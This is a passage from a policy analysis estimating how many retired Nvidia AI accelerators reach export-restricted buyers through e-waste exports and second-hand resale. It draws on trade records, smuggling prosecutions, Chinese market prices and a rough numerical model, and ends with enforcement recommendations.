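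### Brokers of Shame

The second kind of evidence comes from trade records. Basel Action Network's *Brokers of Shame* (October 2025), which the group summarizes in *Following the Smoke* (2025), names ten American companies that together appear to have exported more than 10,000 containers of possible e-waste between January 2023 and February 2025. Snowden puts the total weight at about 169,000 tonnes and the value at over $1 billion. The companies are Attan Recycling, Corporate eWaste Solutions, Creative Metals Group, EDM, First American Metals, GEM Iron and Metal, Greenland Resource, IQA Metals, PPM Recycling and Semsotai. The group does not accuse them of specific crimes, but wants regulators and auditors to examine their shipments.

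Its researchers started with bills of lading and commercial trade data, which show what an exporter declared and where the container was going. They compared the declared goods with each company's public description of its business. If an electronics recycler declared raw metals, they judged the declaration "highly unlikely" and counted the container as possible e-waste. They also watched crews load containers at recycling yards, matched the containers' identification numbers to arrivals at Malaysian ports, and put GPS trackers in some shipments.

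This is a sensible way to find suspicious containers, but it can overcount waste. Electronics recyclers produce aluminum and steel when they take servers apart, and clean metal is often exempt from the Basel rules. After an earlier alert from the group about plastic, Malaysian officials opened several containers and released them because the contents were legal.

The best check on the method comes from Malaysia in 2024. Basel Action Network's *Massive e-Waste Seizure in Malaysia Follows Tip-Off from Global Waste Watchdog Group* reports that the group had flagged 453 containers, and that officials detained 301 of them and found illegal e-waste in 106, about 35% of those detained. At that rate, about 3,500 of the ten companies' 10,000 containers would have held illegal e-waste. The real share could be higher, since officials may not have finished their searches, and the group later counted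 329 seizures by March 2025. It could also be lower, because the group presumably flagged the containers it found most suspicious.

The national estimate is rougher still. The group thinks about 2,000 containers of e-waste, weighing 33,000 tonnes in total, leave American ports every month. The ten companies averaged about 385 containers a month over the 26-month study, so about four-fifths of the national figure must come from other exporters.

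### The companies' replies

Four companies answered questions from the Associated Press, according to Ghosal. PPM Recycling said it complied with all regulations and used certified partners. Greenland Resource said it was reviewing the allegations. Corporate eWaste Solutions said it followed strict environmental standards but that some details of its recycling were industrial secrets. Semsotai accused the group of bias and said it exported only working components for reuse, not scrap. If so, its shipments may not be waste. The published summary does not connect Semsotai with accelerators, but if a company that did handle them gave the same answer, the question would be whether its exports needed a licence.

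Eight of the ten companies held R2v3 certification at one or more sites, and nine had either a voluntary certification or approval from California's e-waste program. Mike Easterbrook, chief of global standards at SERI, which runs R2v3, told Snowden that the last certified facility in the chain is responsible for checking where controlled material finally goes. SERI said it would treat the report as a tip and take action where appropriate. The Basel Action Network runs e-Stewards, a rival to R2v3, so it has an interest in making R2v3 look weak. But the shipping records come from other sources, and anyone who pays for the data can check them.

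A retailer's safeguards don't seem to be enough to prevent exports. Best Buy, the electronics retailer, requires its recyclers to hold either e-Stewards or R2 certification and audits them regularly. The group left devices with trackers at Best Buy and later followed some of them into shipments involving EDM and to other destinations abroad. Best Buy has since begun testing additional audits.

### Ordinary chips have come back from scrap

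Working chips have survived this trade before. In May 2012 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on counterfeit electronic parts in American military equipment. Its investigators had found about 1,800 suspected cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts, some of them in military helicopters and cargo planes. The committee followed over 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and traced more than 70% of the parts in them to China.

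Much of the raw material for counterfeit chips was e-waste from the United States and other rich countries. Workers in southern China pulled chips off old circuit boards, washed and dried them, sanded off the markings and printed new ones. A dealer could then sell a used chip as new, or a cheap chip as a better one. The Government Accountability Office tested this market by buying 16 parts online through a fictitious company. None was genuine, and sellers filled four orders for part numbers that didn't exist.

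The Senate's findings show that chips can leave a country as scrap, survive rough handling and return to use in large numbers. Most of those parts, unlike accelerators, were small and cheap, and dealers had to disguise them to make money. An H100 is worth the most when buyers can identify it, and they can test it. Its package is also more delicate than an ordinary chip, so prying it off a hot board might well ruin it, but a scrapyard worker could unscrew an SXM module in one piece.

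Dead modules could also be useful, because an owner faking the destruction of working H100s would need broken ones to pass off in their place, and foreign scrapyards could supply them.

A law signed in December 2011 made defense contractors responsible for detecting counterfeit parts, but Congress has not restricted the exports that supply the counterfeiters. The Responsible Electronics Recycling Act, introduced in 2011 and again in 2013, would have banned exports of toxic used electronics to developing countries. The later Secure E-Waste Export and Recycling Act, which was explicitly about counterfeits, would have banned e-waste exports with a few exceptions, including tested, working equipment and material destroyed so that it could no longer serve its original purpose. The House included this text in a large technology bill in 2022, but the final CHIPS and Science Act left it out.

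The second bill would have helped with accelerators by barring brokers from exporting whole, untested modules as scrap. A broker would have had to either destroy a module or test it, and after testing it would have known if it was selling a working AI chip. Sales of working modules would have been left to the chip controls, because the bill made an exception for working equipment.

### Would anyone put an H100 in a scrap container?

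Price is the best reason to doubt that many working accelerators are exported as scrap by accident. The containers described in *Brokers of Shame* average about 17 tonnes and $100,000 each, or roughly $6 a kilogram. A used H100 module priced at $18,500 is worth about $12,000 a kilogram, assuming it weighs 1.5 kg. The 32 modules from one rack would make up 0.3% of an average container's weight but be worth nearly six times as much as its usual load. A broker who recognized them would therefore sell them separately.

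An inspector who opened a scrap container would have little chance of noticing 48 kg of modules among 17 tonnes of boards and metal. But the smugglers that Malaysia has caught with AI chips did not hide them in scrap. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 30 servers at the country's main airport in October 2026. The exporter had declared them as electric components and lacked the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025 for moving powerful American AI chips. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers.

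The 30 servers were worth about $407,000 each, which suggests they were new or nearly new. Anyone shipping goods that valuable has good reason to avoid a slow sea route where officials are already opening containers. Scrap exports seem more likely to carry old chips, broken chips, and modules inside whole servers that someone carelessly sold by weight.

The closest thing to a sighting of exported accelerators is from June 2024, when Malaysian officials showed journalists one of the 106 containers they had seized. GPS News' *Malaysia seizes 106 illegal e-waste containers* (2024) reports that it was full of what looked like server racks. The article doesn't mention accelerators, and a rack may be just an empty steel frame.

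The records behind *Brokers of Shame* also end too early to show what happens to most H100s. They stop in February 2025, little more than two years after the H100 went on sale and before most operators had reason to retire any. Shipments from 2027 or 2028 could contain more of them.

Customs officers could start searching seized e-waste containers for accelerators now. Malaysia seized 344 such containers in 2024 and the first two months of 2025, according to its environment minister, Resource Recycling reported. If inspectors had searched all of them thoroughly and found no accelerators, and the containers were a fair sample, fewer than about 0.9% of e-waste containers would carry any, with 95% confidence. At 2,000 containers a month, up to 17 a month could still contain accelerators. However, seized containers aren't a fair sample, and UNITAR's *Global Transboundary E-waste Flows Monitor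 2022* (2022) calls for better seizure data before estimating the total illegal trade.

The Basel Action Network could also repeat its tracker study with a few dead A100s to see whether recyclers export them. If officers find a module in a seized container, Nvidia should be able to identify the first buyer from the serial number, and investigators could then ask that buyer for its disposal records.

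## How many retired accelerators reach restricted buyers through resale?

A working accelerator is more likely to reach a restricted buyer (someone who needs an American export licence and doesn't have one) through an ordinary second-hand sale than in a scrap container, because it is too valuable to ship as scrap. Most such buyers are in China, but *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor told the South China Morning Post he also sells to Russians and Iranians. No public case appears to trace a diverted accelerator back to a decommissioned data center. A rough calculation, based mostly on guesses, suggests that several thousand retired chips a year might be diverted, compared with hundreds of thousands of new ones.

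### Two places to buy retired accelerators

In October 2026 Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, listed a decommissioned supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reports that it has 300 racks, 9,600 A100s and 4,200 CPUs. Hunt's *Core 4 Solutions Lists $59.7 Million Ebay Core 4 Solutions Ai Cluster* (2026) reports that each rack has four compute servers with eight 40 GB A100s each, which matches the total (300 × 4 × 8 = 9,600). The A100s are on SXM4 modules, so a buyer could sell them separately.

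So many identical servers suggest a single former owner, but Hunt doesn't name one. Hunt also mentions no buyer checks or export limits. Hunt warns that nobody has independently verified the specifications and advises buyers to check the serial numbers before paying.

This doesn't mean Core 4 is doing anything wrong. It needs no export licence to sell A100s to an American company for domestic use, and FedEx Ground delivers mainly within the United States and Canada. Few buyers could pay $60 million without Core 4 learning who they are. The greater risk is that the buyer later breaks up the cluster and resells it as 300 racks, 1,200 servers or 9,600 modules to buyers Core 4 doesn't know.

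Another outlet opened on July 17, 2026, when Compute Exchange launched a marketplace for used accelerators, mainly H100s and A100s. Buyers submit requests, and the company matches them with "qualified suppliers" and helps with logistics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands. Carmen Li of Silicon Data is also Compute Exchange's chief executive.

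SiliconANGLE doesn't explain where the suppliers get their GPUs, what checks are made on buyers, or whether sales abroad are allowed, though Compute Exchange may well have good answers. Qualifying the suppliers mainly protects buyers from bad sellers, but export controls depend on sellers knowing who is buying.

New chips now get more scrutiny than resold ones. Since May 31, 2026, Nvidia has checked who ultimately owns each buyer, and its checks include data center visits and interviews with end users, according to Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor. Nvidia isn't a party to most second-hand sales, so buyers in those sales face similar checks only if the sellers choose to do them.

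### What a used A100 is worth in China

Chinese companies want old accelerators. After Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, in 2025, the trade publication Digitimes reported surging demand for used A100s and H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that firms strip down the cards and rebuild them into cheap inference systems. Broken cards may find buyers too. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs.

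Chip traders told the Financial Times that A100 server prices rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. That article converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another. *倒卖B300*, an article about Shenzhen's server brokers in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, implies a rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar, which would make 600,000 yuan about $90,000.

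The price per chip depends on how many accelerators each server holds, which the article doesn't specify. Servers commonly hold eight. Harbin Institute of Technology, which does research for the Chinese military, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Manufacturers also sold A100 servers with four.

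| Offer | Price per server | Per chip, if eight | Per chip, if four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 4's asking price | $49,750 | $6,200 | Not applicable |
| China, late 2025 | $30,000 | $3,700 | $7,500 |
| China, June 2026, highest price | $90,000 | $11,200 | $22,400 |

Core 4's price per chip includes a share of everything else in the racks. Suppose someone bought the whole cluster at that price and sold the 1,200 compute servers in China at the highest June price. With eight chips per server, the gain would be about $48 million before smuggling costs. At the late-2025 price, the same person would have lost about $24 million. The incentive to divert this cluster is therefore recent and could disappear if Chinese prices fall.

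A buyer might negotiate a lower price, because Core 4 accepts offers. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) estimates that the A100s alone are worth about $24 million, or $2,500 each, and the main components together about $28 million. Someone who paid only about $28 million could have made a small profit even at late-2025 prices, before smuggling costs.

New servers are still far more profitable to smuggle. In October 2026 a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $550,000 in the United States and over 17 million yuan, or $2.5 million, in Shenzhen, according to 财经杂志. The difference of about $2 million is about 50 times the $40,000 or so for one of Core 4's A100 servers at the highest June price. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the markup on B300 servers at five to six times by late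 November.

These are asking prices in a market full of fraud. One broker told 财经杂志 that a two-month search for B300s had ended without a sale. Even so, the shortage seems to be pushing buyers toward older chips. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300s by early December, and that customers who wanted chips immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. Since November 16, an American rule has also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, which removed one alternative to buying them.

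### Did any diverted chips come from decommissioning?

Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until October 2022, so a used A100 on sale in Shenzhen didn't necessarily come from an American data center. Those legally bought machines are now at least four years old, about the age at which many operators retire them. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that the A100s in the smuggling reports of 2023 could have come from stock bought before the ban. In 2024, Reuters couldn't determine whether 11 little-known Chinese retailers of servers with restricted chips were selling stockpiles from before the rules tightened, as SCMP reported.

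Selling controlled chips within China is not illegal there, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI. The surge in used A100s could therefore consist largely of Chinese operators' own retired equipment, which would involve no new diversion.

American prosecutions provide better evidence of where smuggled chips came from, and this evidence suggests that most were new. The largest case that clearly involves A100s is in Florida. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. They bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a front company that never handled any real estate. One of the defendants, Brian Raymond, ran an Alabama hardware distributor that had acquired its stock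 legally through official channels, according to Tom's Hardware.

These A100s were therefore more likely to be new or unused stock than retired equipment. However, Fortune (2025) reports that Janford also bought from a second, unnamed American company. The A100 design was already four years old, so a reseller could have supplied some used units. None of the three accounts mentions used chips.

In the Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. In a related case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used straw purchasers who falsely told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. This would probably work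 at least as well on second-hand dealers, who have less experience with export rules than large manufacturers. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly came straight from the manufacturer.

The September 2026 report from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, covers three ways for restricted chips to reach China:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Little-known suppliers had included them in much larger contracts.
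- Traders diverted 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with possible Chinese owners, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

C4ADS doesn't separate new chips from retired ones. The 56 university chips averaged about $30,000 each, nearly three times the highest June price for an A100 in an eight-chip server. That suggests they were mostly newer models, unless the suppliers padded the prices. Megaspeed's chips were new when it imported them. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI counts about 50,000 as possibly diverted.

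Chinese purchasing records can identify the last seller in China, but they too seldom identify the data center where a chip used to run. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) reviewed more than 3,800 military and government records and found 374 companies involved in buying A100s, H100s and similar chips. Tax invoices show that the Chinese company Sharetronic bought almost 300 restricted servers and sold them to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The servers' origin is unclear, but at about $300,000 each they were probably new or nearly new.

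The best evidence of a second-hand route comes from GamersNexus, a video channel that reviews computer hardware. Its reporters spoke to a Chinese buyer in the United States who collected video cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China. Another smuggler drove through several western states with a GPU-testing rig in the car. These people dealt in used or individually bought cards, and nothing connects them to a decommissioned data center. But they already knew how to find, test and export chips in small quantities, and could do the same with A100 modules.

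The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that decommissioned chips rarely reach China. Few H100s have been old enough to retire, and investigators often start with the records of manufacturers and distributors, which cover new sales best. Nvidia's sales records for seized chips could help answer the question, since a chip that left the country years after its first sale had probably been used.

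### A rough estimate

The number of retired accelerators that reach restricted buyers in a year is:

diverted chips = chips retired × share leaving the operator × share not destroyed × share diverted

Each share applies to what is left after the previous step. If operators retire 500,000 chips, half leave their hands, 80% of those escape destruction and 5% of the survivors reach restricted buyers, the result is 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 10,000. All four inputs are illustrative, and reasonable people could choose quite different ones:

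| Input | Low | Illustrative | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips retired in a year | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share leaving the operator | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share of those not destroyed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share of those diverted | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Chips diverted in a year | 180 | 10,000 | About 100,000 |

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, the inputs are independent, and equal percentage errors in either direction are equally likely, the 90% range for the result is about 700 to 27,000, with a middle value of about 4,200. The middle value is below 10,000 because most of the illustrative inputs are above the middle of their ranges.

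A vendor's estimate is a weak check on the first input. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts the resale value of GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. That would be about 110,000 GPUs a year if all were H100s at $18,500 each, or about 580,000 if all were A100s at $3,650, the middle of the company's A100 price range. The company doesn't explain its method, and it has a reason to make the market look large because it sells into it.

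Operators may also keep old chips longer than the vendor expects. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Longer use means fewer chips are retired now and more later, although the A100s will be nine years old by then and worth much less.

The second and third inputs matter less because they can't vary as much. Large operators move many chips to lighter work, which lowers the share that leaves, and owners have little reason to shred a working H100 they could sell. No published figure gives either share for accelerators specifically.

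The diverted share accounts for over half of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China had received about 3% of the world's AI computing power through smuggling by the end of 2025, so 5% for used chips is a reasonable order of magnitude. The true share could be higher because second-hand sellers check buyers less, or lower because smugglers make more money on new servers.

Repeated sales could also raise the estimate. If a module is sold three times and has a 5% chance of diversion at each sale, its overall chance of diversion is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The illustrative estimate would then rise from 10,000 to about 28,500, though the later diversions might happen years after the chips left the data center.

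### Comparison with new chips

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI uses similar methods, combining court cases with reports of how much Chinese dealers sell. It also converts the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same work, with an A100 counting as about 0.32 of an H100.

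| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| Smuggled in 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Retired chips diverted in a year, if all are A100s | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| Retired chips diverted in a year, if all are H100s | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On these numbers, diverted retired chips would be nearly 4% of the number smuggled in 2025, but only 0.7% to 2% of the computing power. Epoch AI's 90% range for the number smuggled that year is 110,000 to 751,000 chips, and even the low end is 11 times the illustrative estimate for diverted retired chips. A smuggling estimate based on what Chinese dealers sell could already include some retired foreign chips.

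Of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of individual cases, 466 (0.3%) are A100s. The list understates the share of older chips, because large cases are easier to find and mostly involve newer chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes in its model that about 17% of smuggled chips were A100s, and Grunewald and Fist assume about 33% in theirs. Those shares would amount to about 29,000 to 45,000 A100s. H100s were too new in 2024 for most operators to retire, so retired chips would have been a minority of all smuggled chips even if every smuggled A100 was second-hand.

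### Should enforcement concentrate on new chips?

For now, it makes more sense to concentrate on new chips than on retired ones. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro allegations alone, as many as the illustrative estimate implies would reach restricted buyers from retired stock in eight years. New chips are also more powerful, and they come from a few manufacturers that the government can question. BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, so it would be hard to justify sending one to look for 32 old A100s while thousands of new B300s were going missing.

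Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a serious problem even for new chips, calling it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggled chips may be a small part of Nvidia's sales, but their share of China's computing power matters more for export controls. The same 3% of the world's computing power would be about a third of China's, by Epoch AI's estimate.

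The argument for paying attention to retired chips is mainly about the future. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If operators eventually retire a fifth of that number each year, and the other illustrative inputs stay the same, about 80,000 chips would be diverted each year. Many would be H100s or better, so their total computing power could be about half that of the chips smuggled to China in 2024.

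Stricter checks on new chips could also push buyers toward old ones. A100 servers tripled in price in China while American authorities were cracking down on smuggling and Chinese customs officers were blocking legal imports of the H200. Buyers who can't get B300s already settle for A100s, and a dealer who can't pass Nvidia's interviews might well turn to a second-hand marketplace. The diverted share could then rise well above 5% even if sellers of used chips remain as careful as they are now.

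Both trends might be weaker than this suggests. Retired chips will have to compete with better Chinese ones, and the United States may relax its rules. According to 方, President Trump has said China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two to three years, once newer hardware is available. If that happens, many accelerators could become legal to export to China at about the time their owners retire them.

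Grunewald and Fist propose a rule that would help with both kinds of chip. Exporters would have to notify the government when they export or re-export a controlled chip, and owners would have to do so when they transfer one. The rule targets chips outside the United States, so it would cover a used H100 that a Malaysian data center sells to a broker, but probably not Core 4's sale to an American buyer. In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS also recommends stronger checks on intermediaries.

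A buyer's signature is not a sufficient check. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a second case linked to Supermicro servers. One of the companies selling the GPUs received a certificate naming another company as the end user, but the defendants allegedly planned to ship the chips to China through Thailand. A second-hand seller could also confirm that the buyer's site has enough power and cooling for the chips.

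A few large sales could account for much of the risk, so regulators wouldn't need to watch every sale. If one buyer diverted all of Core 4's 9,600 A100s, that would nearly equal the illustrative estimate for a full year. Compute Exchange's requests also start in the hundreds. A rule for sales of 100 or more controlled accelerators would cover both and exempt a university selling one old server, although smugglers could split their orders to avoid it.
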